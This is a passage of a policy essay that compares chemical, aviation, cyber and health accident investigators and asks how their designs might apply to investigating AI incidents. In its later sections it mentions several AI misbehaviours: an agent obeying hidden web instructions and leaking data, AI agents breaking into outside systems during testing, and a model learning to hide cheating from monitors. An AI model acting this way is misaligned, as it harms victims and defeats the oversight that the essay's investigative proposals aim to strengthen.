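The pipe was made of steel with too little silicon to resist sulphur in hot oil. Chevron's specialists had known about this kind of corrosion for years and had recommended inspecting every section of the vulnerable piping, but the refinery had not done so. California's rules did not require those inspections. They required a company to analyse hazards but gave inspectors little basis to object if the analysis led to no action.

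The CSB recommended that California require refineries to review how each process could damage its equipment, and to use the safest practicable design instead of relying on alarms and procedures. California's new refinery rules, which took effect in October 2017, contain versions of both requirements. The rules also require companies to assess their safety culture and include workers in decisions about hazards.

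The CSB deserves only part of the credit. A working group that the governor set up after the fire reached similar conclusions, unions campaigned for the rules, and another refinery explosion, at Torrance in 2015, added to the pressure. California also declined the CSB's most ambitious proposal, a "safety case" system in which a refinery must satisfy the regulator that it has controlled its risks, much as Ortega would require of AI developers. The CSB's members had disagreed about that idea before endorsing it.

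Still, this is about as much influence as an investigator without legal power can expect. The CSB explained publicly why a refinery could follow the rules and still have a fire, and it gave a state government that already wanted to act a detailed proposal to work from. It helped that the state's rules covered fewer than twenty refineries, whereas a dust standard would have applied to workplaces in dozens of industries, many of them run by small firms.

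The American Petroleum Institute, the trade body that writes most refinery standards, took longer. In its 2015 report, the CSB asked the institute to strengthen its guidance. The institute published one of the changes on 24 October 2024, and the CSB accepted this as an alternative to what it had requested (Coyle, 2024, *CSB Updates Status of Seven Accident Investigation Recommendation*). The CSB had also wanted the institute to require inspection or replacement of vulnerable piping, but accepted an alternative there too, according to CSB records.

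### Why the record differs from the NTSB's

The NTSB sends a large share of its recommendations to a few federal agencies, which it deals with every year and which must answer to Congress. The CSB's recipients are more scattered and include small manufacturers, city councils, fire-code committees and foreign suppliers, many of which will never hear from it again. A typical company has just had a fatal explosion, wants to reopen or reassure its workers, and can make the requested changes on its own premises, which probably explains much of the CSB's 96%.

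Public attention also differs. Most members of Congress fly regularly, but few work in chemical plants. The deaths at Chatsworth led to a train-control law within weeks, while the 14 deaths at Imperial Sugar led to a bill that the Senate did not pass. The CSB has tried to reach people directly, and its animated video reconstructions of accidents have had more than 70 million views. In November 2026 it released a video about shutting off chemicals remotely, so that workers don't have to walk into a fire to close a valve. The recommendations to the EPA and OSHA on that subject had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

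The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board have had much the same experience with expensive national rules. The NTSB got its train-control rule only after Congress ordered it, and Congress never ordered OSHA to issue a rule on combustible dust.

### The backlog and how the CSB cleared it

A staff shortage hurt the CSB's investigations more than the acceptance rate of its recommendations. In August 2022 the CSB had filled only 27 of its 44 posts, and 12 investigators were working on 17 open cases, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. Some of the accidents dated from 2016. The CSB's report on the Didion mill explosion came out more than six years after the accident, so other mills waited that long for the full findings.

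The chair had resigned that July, and Owens took over. Over the next three years the CSB published 22 reports on 24 accidents, with 161 recommendations, and finished the last of its old cases in December 2023. The CSB credits its new leadership. More money must have helped too, since the agency's budget had risen from $12 million in fiscal year 2021 to $14.4 million in 2023. By 2025 it had 42 staff. The four investigations it completed in fiscal year 2025 took between 12 and 15 months each, which compares well with the NTSB's target of 12 to 24 months.

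So the CSB's design did not make the delays unavoidable, but they do show how easily such a small body can stop working properly. Losing a few investigators can halt a good part of the CSB's work, while for the NTSB it is an inconvenience.

### Six attempts at abolition

President Trump has proposed abolishing the CSB in all six of his budgets that have dealt with it since 2017, and Congress has refused each time it has reached a decision. For fiscal year 2026, the House wanted to give it $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million. The two chambers settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, and the president signed the bill in January 2026.

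Two months later the administration tried again. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* relays the president's proposal to give the agency $0. On 26 May, a tank of caustic chemicals ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. The CSB sent a team, though the agency might close before the team finished its work. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) quotes the White House budget office as calling the CSB "redundant" because the EPA and OSHA already have the necessary authority.

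This argument has some merit, since both regulators can investigate chemical accidents and did so without the CSB in the 1990s. But OSHA normally has only six months after a violation to issue a citation, and its inspectors look for violations. The CSB's investigations usually take longer, and several of its most useful findings, like the one about California's refinery rules, were about gaps in the law. The saving would also be small. At $14 million a year, it is less than 2% of the $750 million in property damage from a single refinery explosion in Philadelphia in 2019.

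The House bill would give the CSB $8 million for fiscal year 2027, $6 million less than the year before, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Congress has not settled the final figure. In September it passed a stopgap law that funds federal agencies until 11 December (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). As of 7 December, negotiators had not agreed on what would follow (Cohen, *BGOV Budget*, 2026).

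Even with full funding, the CSB would be short of members. The law provides for five, but the board has had only two since July 2025, both nominated by President Biden. Their terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*. Closing a recommendation requires a vote of the members. If the Senate confirms nobody before those terms end, the CSB could have staff and money but no one able to decide whether a company had carried out a recommendation.

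## Whether independent investigators stay independent

The CSB has survived the president's attempts to abolish it because Congress created it by statute and has kept funding it. Four other investigators have had different protections and problems, and their histories suggest that a founding statute and a legal right to evidence are more durable than rules against dismissing an investigator's leaders.

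### The board that ended with a memo

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened it in February 2022 to review serious cyberattacks and recommend improvements. Greene (2025), in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, describes it as an advisory body loosely modelled on the NTSB. Unlike NTSB members, CSRB members all had other jobs. They were senior officials and outside cybersecurity experts, many from industry, and a DHS under secretary chaired the board. The board also could not subpoena evidence. In 2023 DHS asked Congress to give it that power and a statute of its own, but Congress did neither.

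The board didn't fully control what it investigated either. Biden's order told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies had entered federal agencies through an update to widely used software, but the board began with a flaw in a free software component called Log4j and never reported on SolarWinds. Officials said others had already studied the attack closely. But DHS was one of the agencies the spies had breached, so it had a conflict of interest in deciding what its own board should examine.

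In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report of April 2024 concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also found that Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, later realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and corrected it only after the board asked repeatedly.

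A part-time board inside a government department could therefore be very blunt about one of the government's largest suppliers. But Microsoft had cooperated, probably in part because it sells so much to federal agencies, and a company with less to lose could have refused. Using industry experts also created conflicts of interest. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and stayed out of this review.

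Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft moved its signing keys into more secure hardware and tied part of its top executives' pay to security. The board deserves only some of the credit, since Microsoft had begun its security programme five months before the report. The board also ceased to exist before it could check the company's account of these changes.

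On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting head of DHS dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the order also covered a board on AI safety and security, so it doesn't look like revenge for the Microsoft report. But the order stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argued that Congress would lose information it needed to oversee the government.

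DHS does not seem to have replaced the board. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that Greene was still discussing its future eight months after the dismissals, and that senators including Mark Warner asked the department to bring it back. One former DHS adviser had predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that any new members would tell the department what it wanted to hear, but so far the greater loss has been that nobody does the board's job.

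### Moving England's health investigator into the regulator

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates the causes of harm to patients in England without assigning blame. It began in 2017 as a branch hosted by a National Health Service body that oversaw hospitals, so it depended on an organisation whose decisions it might have to criticise. It also had no special law to keep what staff told it confidential. Under a 2022 Act, HSSIB became a separate public body in October 2023, with powers to enter premises and demand evidence. The Act also created a "safe space" by making it an offence to disclose what witnesses say, with exceptions such as a High Court order or a serious and continuing risk to patients.

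Less than two years later, the government wanted to move HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Penny Dash's review of patient safety, published in July 2025, proposed the move. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, it was one of nine recommendations and would make HSSIB a discrete branch of the regulator. This would replace institutional separation with functional separation.

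The UK government hopes to reduce duplication and coordinate investigations better with oversight (*Health Bill* fact sheet). It told the committee examining the bill that HSSIB had been "isolated", which made it less effective, and that the CQC would keep its regulatory and investigative functions separate (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*). The government's argument has some merit, because HSSIB can only recommend changes, while the CQC's inspectors already visit hospitals and could check whether anyone had made them.

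The CQC itself objected that its investigators would hold information that its regulatory staff did not know about. In a letter quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, it said it had yet to determine whether any practical arrangement could completely resolve the conflict. Suppose a nurse tells an investigator that a ward is dangerously short of staff. If the investigator tells the regulatory staff, other nurses may stop talking. If the investigator does not, the CQC will have known of a danger and done nothing. An MP pointed out in a Commons debate in July 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, that the CQC has a legal duty to act on information it receives. Witnesses had already warned a select committee in May of a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to Pye (2026), in *Moving NHS safety body into CQC could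 have ‘chilling effect’ for whistleblowers*.

The CQC doesn't see this information now, so the merger would not hide anything new from it. The exception for serious and continuing risks should also cover the worst cases. Denmark's aviation regulator receives confidential reports itself, which suggests that a strong enough law can make people trust a regulator. If Parliament keeps disclosure an offence, the damage to candour may be smaller than critics fear.

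The move would do more harm to HSSIB's ability to criticise the regulator. Dash had earlier reviewed the CQC, and the health secretary told Parliament that her work showed how it "had been letting people down" (UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and care landscape in England* (2025)). He added that the CQC was on a clear path to recovery. When inspectors missed something, an investigator inside the CQC would still have to decide how plainly to criticise its own organisation.

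HSSIB (2026) has asked for its work to stay distinct from regulation but has not campaigned publicly to stop the transfer. Abolishing HSSIB requires an Act of Parliament, and the bill was in committee in July 2026. In September HSSIB was still operating under its own name, with an interim chief executive, and had recently opened an investigation into AI tools that listen to conversations in hospitals (Taylor, 2026, in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*).

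### Help from the companies under investigation

The NTSB depends on industry through its party system, which brings the companies involved in an accident into the fact-finding. These companies must supply technical experts, and the NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants. The companies can submit proposed findings, but they take no part in the NTSB's analysis.

Boeing's engineers know a 737 better than any public investigator could, and a company that learns of a fault early can start to fix it before the final report. But the same company may be facing lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it sees evidence as it emerges while the victims' families have to wait. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied the system for the NTSB around 2000 and warned that parties' stake in future lawsuits could affect the help they gave. It recommended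 that the NTSB use more independent experts, which would cost money.

Still, the NTSB has reached conclusions that parties strongly opposed. After a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that one of the pilots had probably caused the crash by holding down a rudder pedal. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a valve had most likely jammed and swung the rudder the wrong way. Regulators later required a redesigned rudder system.

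The NTSB can also discipline parties. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California after the company published information about the crash, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. The NTSB finished the inquiry without Tesla as a party and criticised the design of Tesla's driver-assistance system. In June 2024, after Boeing discussed the inquiry into the Alaska Airlines door panel with journalists, the NTSB stopped sharing its information with Boeing but let the company remain a party.

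The NTSB can exclude a company from an investigation and still subpoena the evidence it needs, which METR could not do at OpenAI. Working closely with industry is therefore much less of a risk to the NTSB's independence. However, the NTSB can still miss evidence it doesn't know exists, as it did with Boeing's fuel-tank study.

### Dismissing NTSB members

By law, the president may remove an NTSB member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025 a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, a Democrat whom Biden had appointed, to say that his position was terminated immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, and Brown sued.

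Brown's lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group, argued that Congress may protect the members of expert bodies that do not wield substantial executive power. The NTSB seemed to qualify, since it can't make rules or fine anyone for causing an accident. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, 2026). On 31 October a federal judge applied that decision to Brown's case. She held that NTSB members do wield executive power, so Congress cannot shield them from removal. She also dismissed Brown's discrimination claim but left him free to refile it.

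Under a district court's ruling, the president can dismiss NTSB members for any reason that isn't otherwise illegal, though a higher court could still overturn it. If the ruling stands, members of a new federal investigation board with similar powers would probably have no more protection from dismissal.

The Senate had already voted 50 to 45 to give Brown's seat to John DeLeeuw. He was a pilot and executive at American Airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). American's regional jet was one of the two aircraft in the Washington collision. The NTSB had determined the cause of that accident a month earlier, but it is still judging the responses to its recommendations, some of which would cost airlines money.

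In March 2026 the White House dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, who had been the public face of the NTSB's response to the collision. It alleged that he drank on the job and harassed staff, which he denied (PBS News, 2026). Inman is a Republican, so the president was not removing only the other party's appointees. The board then had two members from each party, and the president could appoint a third Republican (Fortune, 2026). In August the vice chairman announced his retirement. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived by 2 October. The board needs three members for a quorum.

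The dismissals have not visibly softened the NTSB's findings. It faulted the FAA over the Washington collision after Brown's removal, and its chair was still complaining about the lack of progress weeks after the Supreme Court weakened her own protection from dismissal. However, most of the FAA's failures predated this administration, so criticising them carried less political risk than it might have. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a nervous member had asked staff to tone down a sentence.

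### South Korea moves its investigators out of the ministry

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed without its wheels down at Muan airport in South Korea. It slid off the runway and hit a concrete structure supporting landing antennas, and 179 of the 181 people aboard died. The country's air accident investigators belonged to the transport ministry, which shared responsibility for the airport. Current and former ministry officials served on the investigation board, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Wonyi*, and the victims' families objected that the ministry was in effect investigating itself.

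The families had good reason to worry. Immediately after the crash, the authorities claimed that the concrete structure complied with regulations. More than a year later, the ministry admitted that the structure did not meet safety standards and had probably contributed to the high death toll, according to AvioRadar's *South Korea admits safety lapse at Muan Airport*. Financial News' *Police refer seven Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport officials* (2026) reported that police referred the seven to prosecutors in August 2026 on suspicion of drafting and distributing false documents. No public evidence shows that the ministry directed the investigators' conclusions, but they answered to the ministry, which had a strong interest in what they found.

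Distrust still slowed the investigation. In July 2025 the board planned to announce provisional findings, but the announcement did not go ahead after the families objected that the interim report focused too narrowly on pilot error (Asia News Network's *One year after Jeju Air disaster, families still wait for answers*). By the first anniversary of the crash, police had booked 44 officials as suspects in a separate inquiry. Parliament had also set up an 18-member panel, partly to find out whether government agencies had covered up or played down any of the official investigation's findings, according to The Kathmandu Post's *South Korea parliament passes bill to launch probe* (2025).

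South Korea then moved the board from the ministry to the prime minister. By July 2026 it had a new chair, aerospace professor Choi Ki-young (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*). Choi promised to speed up the Jeju Air investigation, which had by then lasted more than 18 months. The San Juan Daily Star quoted a former NTSB investigator who called the reform "absolutely a step forward", although the transition left parts of the inquiry in limbo.

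The reform separates the board from the aviation regulator but not from the government, because the prime minister supervises both the board and the transport ministry. Only two of the board's 11 seats are full-time, so most members will have other jobs, as the CSRB's did. Independence also does not guarantee competence. In April 2026 the government held 12 officials responsible for failures including the poor recovery of victims' remains, and it faulted the investigation board among other bodies (양 (2026), in *정부 "12·29 여객기 참사 부실 수습 등 책임 있는 공직자 12명 문책"*).

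### Reports that never appear

An investigator can also fail by not publishing its findings. An executive of IATA, the airlines' trade association, told Reuters in November 2026 that countries publish final reports on only about half of the air accidents they investigate under international rules (Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026)). Those rules generally call for a final report within a year. China has still not published one on the China Eastern crash of 2022.

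The head of the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, said the usual explanation is a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also sensitive because investigators suspect that someone crashed the aircraft deliberately. In China, the aviation regulator runs accident investigations, so the Chinese case fits the argument for separation. But the one-half figure covers every kind of agency, and a separate investigator without enough engineers would also struggle to finish its reports.

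### Which protections lasted

| Investigator | What failed or is at risk | What held |
|---|---|---|
| CSRB | Its existence, and control over its choice of cases | Freedom to criticise a major company |
| HSSIB | Its separation from the regulator, if the bill passes | Its legal powers and the safe space, as of September 2026 |
| NTSB | Its members' protection from dismissal | Subpoenas, publication and criticism of the FAA |
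| South Korea's board | The public's trust, while it belonged to the ministry | Too early to judge after the move |

A founding statute seems to matter most. An acting secretary could end the CSRB in a day because no law required it to exist. The British government needs an Act of Parliament to abolish HSSIB, and that has given MPs, health experts and even the CQC months to object in public. A government with a large majority can usually pass such an Act, so a statute is more likely to delay abolition and expose it to scrutiny than to prevent it.

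Legal powers over evidence and a duty to publish are probably next in importance. They let the NTSB continue an investigation when it is in a dispute with a company, and they still apply when the president replaces a board member. They would help less if a president filled the board with people unwilling to criticise the government, because the members vote on the probable cause. Rules against dismissal should prevent that, but in the United States they now look like the least reliable protection.

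Four cases can't firmly establish this order. All four attracted attention because somebody dismissed, disbanded or reorganised the investigators, so they don't show how often that happens. The two American bodies also lost members under the same president. Comparing how often agencies inside and outside transport ministries publish their final reports would give better evidence, and whoever counted the missing reports could probably do this.

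## How far the record applies to AI, and what mixed designs offer

The NTSB and the CSB work in industries with long-established regulators, equipment that stays in use for decades, and wreckage that outside engineers can examine. AI in the United States has none of these. Some of these differences strengthen the case for a separate investigator and others weaken it, but several have more to do with the powers an investigator needs than with which agency it belongs to.

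### Who would receive the recommendations

The United States has no general AI regulator to receive an investigator's recommendations, as the FAA receives the NTSB's, so an American AI investigator would have to address most of its recommendations to companies. Companies usually carry out recommendations about their own premises, but a recommendation to one developer does not bind the others.

This is a reason to create an AI regulator, but that regulator need not run the investigations. A separate investigator could start work before the regulator exists. Its findings would help Congress decide which rules to write, and no regulator would yet have past decisions to defend. In aviation the regulator came first, and Congress took almost fifty years to fully separate accident investigation from it.

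### Evidence and experts in a few companies

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. If an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger, the agent's mistake in obeying is a cognitive error, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to screen what the agent reads is a system factor. System factors also include training data and methods. To test these explanations, an investigator needs activity logs, documents about the system, access to the system itself, and details of the tools the agent used.

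Most of that is on the developer's servers. Victims hold some of it, as Hugging Face did, but they can't see how a model was trained. Even the developer may struggle to find the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company suspected several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had done harm in combination. An outsider without the training records could hardly have identified those changes.

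The shortage of experts slightly favours the regulator. A few companies hold most of the evidence, which favours any body that can subpoena it over one that relies on voluntary cooperation. Having so few companies also makes confidential reporting harder. NASA can hide one pilot's report among thousands, but anyone in the AI industry could probably guess which company had reported a break-in by an unreleased model. Legal protection would therefore matter more to AI companies than having their names removed from reports.

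### Models change quickly, and some incidents can be rerun

Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the British test in July 2026, and by September Anthropic had a Mythos 5.1. An inquiry that took the NTSB's usual 12 to 24 months might explain the model's behaviour only after everyone had stopped using it.

How much the pace of AI matters depends on the cause of the incident. A quirk of one training run may disappear when the model is replaced, while a badly configured test network or a habit of setting impossible tasks can affect every later model. A regulator has an advantage when somebody must order a quick change, but outside investigators can also work quickly. The three investigators at OpenAI published four weeks after they started. The pace of AI is therefore a good reason not to copy the NTSB's timetable, but only a modest reason to have the regulator investigate.

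If the developer has saved the model, its instructions and its environment, AI investigators can also restart the incident from any point, change one detail and see what happens, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Crash investigators can't do this. Reruns don't require promising anyone immunity, so they weaken the argument that only a blame-free investigator can learn what happened, and strengthen the case for letting the regulator investigate.

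Records and reruns don't replace human witnesses. Investigators can't learn from a rerun why a manager left a network connected after an engineer's warning. The records can also mislead, as the falsified entries at OpenAI showed. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model when its reasoning mentioned cheating, and the model learned to hide what it was doing. A developer's training methods can therefore make the evidence unreliable long before any incident.

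### Secrets and unlike cases

If an AI investigator published its evidence as fully as the NTSB does, attackers might learn from its file on a break-in by AI agents how to repeat it, or competitors might learn how a company trains its models. The need for secrecy is a reason to prefer officials with legal duties of confidentiality to private outsiders, but not a reason to prefer the regulator to a separate public body. Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch investigates accidents and near misses in the armed services, so official safety investigation is possible even where much of the evidence is presumably secret.

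Secrecy weakens the duty to publish, one of the protections that has held up best at the NTSB. Once an investigator is allowed to withhold material, companies and governments will ask it to withhold whatever embarrasses them. The law could let the investigator decide what to withhold and require it to describe each kind of material it leaves out.

AI incidents also have less in common with one another than air crashes do. The AI Incident Database lists a system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide, and faked faces that got past a bank-style identity check. A finding about one would have little bearing on the others. This favours leaving many incidents to the regulators of particular industries and giving a new AI investigator a narrow remit, such as agents that escape their limits. Within that remit,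 findings should apply widely, because a single model can run in thousands of products.

### Parts that a legislature can combine

A legislature has options between a regulator with every power and an investigator that can only publish, because it can add several provisions to either.

A requirement to respond to recommendations about AI would have to bind developers directly, whereas the American transport law binds only the Secretary of Transportation. It would work better if developers also had to support their responses with evidence, so that they could not simply reply, as the FAA often does, that they have already done enough. Because there are few leading developers, the investigator could pursue each refusal instead of losing track of scattered recipients, as the CSB can.

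A duty to answer does not set a deadline for the repair. The law could add one, perhaps days for disconnecting a server and months for retraining a model, but somebody would need the power to punish lateness. Even then deadlines slip, as when railways finished installing train control five years after the date Congress first set.

The rule on deliberate wrongdoing is the hardest part to write. An investigator that could never alert prosecutors might shelter a company that knew its model was dangerous, but people would give guarded answers if the investigator passed on everything. A narrow rule could let the investigator tell prosecutors that they have reason to look, without sharing its interviews. That rule would still not settle how to treat a manager who knowingly skips a safeguard to release a model sooner, which is not an honest mistake but in many cases is not a crime either.

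Experts seconded for a single inquiry would ease the staff shortage. Many would have worked for the company under investigation or a rival, so they would have to disclose their interests and sometimes step aside, as the Google executive on the Cyber Safety Review Board did in the Microsoft case. Early safety alerts would ease the problem of time, because the investigator could warn other developers about a flaw before establishing the full cause.

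Investigations depend on evidence, so the duty to preserve models and logs has to begin when a company first suspects an incident. OpenAI's decision to encrypt its main model shows how security can conflict with access. A dangerous model should be secured, but the investigator needs a safe way to run it. Logs are large and contain a lot of users' private information, so the law would also have to specify how long companies keep them.

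A state with little power to compel cooperation can bargain for it. The Aspen framework for Utah would have officials, developers and outside experts investigate together, and companies that want relief from state rules would sign a pledge to publish the findings, according to StateScoop. This would give the state some influence, but only over companies that want such relief.

### GovAI's proposal and the industry's

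*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, is the fullest recent attempt to combine such parts. Kara argues that the summer's voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. Existing law did no better, since California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as KQED had concluded from the text of the law. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

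Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish who is responsible for an agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
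7. Require developers to plan their fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth is easy to overlook. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible. Until someone links an incident to the company whose AI caused it, investigators don't know which company's records to demand.

There is good evidence on safe harbours for aircraft pilots but little for companies, so trying them out before making them permanent is reasonable. A trial would need a better measure than the number of reports. Officials could take the incidents that came to light in other ways, through victims or whistleblowers, and count how many the responsible company had already reported.

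The sixth and seventh recommendations could conflict. If a company's report can't be used against it, the company may argue that nobody can use the report to make it repair the fault either. A law could avoid this by penalising the company only for failing to carry out the agreed repair, not for the original incident.

GovAI's summary of the brief calls for independent investigations without specifying who should run them. A public board would meet that requirement, and outside experts might too if the law required companies to admit them. Kara's plan is therefore compatible with a separate investigator but doesn't depend on one.

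The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had taken a different position in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Companies share safety information continually and voluntarily. They report to the authorities when an event meets a legal definition. They respond to an incident by containing it and recovering from it.

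In this scheme, investigation is part of the incident response, which the developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead. They may hire consultants to help find the root cause or coordinate with government agencies in serious cases. OpenAI and Anthropic later followed this arrangement, except that they also gave METR access.

The sharpest disagreement with Kara is over near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, because broad reporting duties could overwhelm officials with trivial reports and make companies less willing to share anything. The first worry is reasonable. Agents depart from their instructions in small ways all the time, and the FAA's loosely defined near-miss figures were hard to interpret. But Denmark kept its compulsory scheme despite a large rise in reports, and a narrow legal definition, covering events such as an agent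 entering an outsider's systems, would exclude most of the trivial reports.

Voluntary sharing also leaves out victims who are not members. The six members signed their agreement in March 2025, and it restricts what they share and how recipients may use it. The Frontier Model Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives no figures. Hugging Face, the company under attack, was not a member, so a warning circulated among the six would not have reached it.

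But its advice on timing is sound. If the law demands a full explanation within days, companies will send guesses. The law should set a short deadline for reporting that an incident happened and a longer one for explaining its cause.

### Britain's inspectors for self-driving vehicles

Britain has legislated for a mixed design in one area of AI. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risk, and the Act states that it does not include establishing blame or liability. They may investigate near misses as well as events that caused damage.

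An inspector can demand information, forbid anyone to disturb evidence and, usually with a warrant, search premises and seize equipment. Obstructing an inspector can lead to up to two years in prison. By default, inspectors can also require the police to let them interview a witness first, even if the witness is a suspect. Anyone who improperly discloses what inspectors collect commits an offence.

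The inspectors will work alongside a regulator with power to punish. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* describes an "in-use" regulator that can fine companies, order them to act, or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. A barrier between the two will stop the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The inspectors can still receive information from the regulator, since they should avoid asking companies for data it already has. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both learning and accountability may need a separate reporting system for each, and Britain is applying much the same idea to investigation.

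The inspectors are less independent than this suggests. They will be civil servants on terms set by the transport secretary, who also decides which vehicles are safe enough to authorise. Britain's air accident investigators also work in the transport secretary's department, but the aviation regulator is outside it. If an authorised car killed someone because the safety test was too lenient, the inspectors would have to criticise the minister who appointed them. South Korea's investigators were in a similar position after the Jeju Air crash.

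The Act also leaves several protections to regulations, which ministers can change more easily than an Act of Parliament. These include rules on whether inspectors must publish their reports, whether courts may use them, and how inspectors follow up their recommendations. The government has said that the recommendations will not be binding. The Act does not require a response to them, although regulations could presumably add that requirement.

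Nobody is doing this work yet. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as "prospective", meaning not in force. In June 2026, the Department for Transport was still consulting on the safety principles for authorising vehicles (*Automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

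Driverless services may start carrying passengers before the authorisation scheme is running. Permits for these services have been available in law since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies hoped to start carrying passengers in London by the end of the year. The inspectors' powers cover only authorised vehicles, so a crash in one of these early services would probably fall outside their remit even if the government appointed inspectors now.

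### One break-in under three designs

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can hack. On day 1 an agent reaches the internet through a badly configured server and copies customer records from a payroll company. The payroll company notices on day 4 but can't tell whose agent it was. On day 9 the developer recognises the agent as its own.

The first design has a separate investigator and no AI regulator. The second has a regulator that also investigates. The third is the first plus a requirement that the developer answer each recommendation publicly within 30 days. In all three, developers must report such an event within three days of discovering it, and the investigating body can demand evidence.

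| Step | Separate investigator | Regulator | Separate investigator with required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer reports by day 12. Stalls if it never recognises its agent | The same, but fear of a fine may also keep it silent | As for the separate investigator |
| Stopping the danger | The investigator can urge a pause in testing. Stalls if the developer carries on | The regulator can order a pause. Stalls if the legal threshold is too high | The investigator can urge a pause. The developer may refuse, but must explain |
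| Finding the cause | The investigator. Stalls in a court fight over evidence, or for lack of experts | The regulator. Stalls if witnesses say little, or if its own decisions are at issue | As for the separate investigator |
| Deciding on repairs | The developer. Stalls if it ignores the advice | The regulator. Stalls if the developer appeals | The developer. Stalls after a reasoned refusal |
| Checking the repairs | The investigator, if the developer cooperates | The regulator, which can inspect and fine | The investigator, using the developer's public answer |

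The eight days between the break-in and the developer's discovery would be lost no matter who investigates. Better ways of tracing agents to their owners, or a warning from the payroll company to every large developer, would shorten that delay.

The regulator's power to order a pause may also be less useful than it looks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk, and stolen payroll records would probably not qualify. The regulator would then have to ask for a pause, as the separate investigator does.

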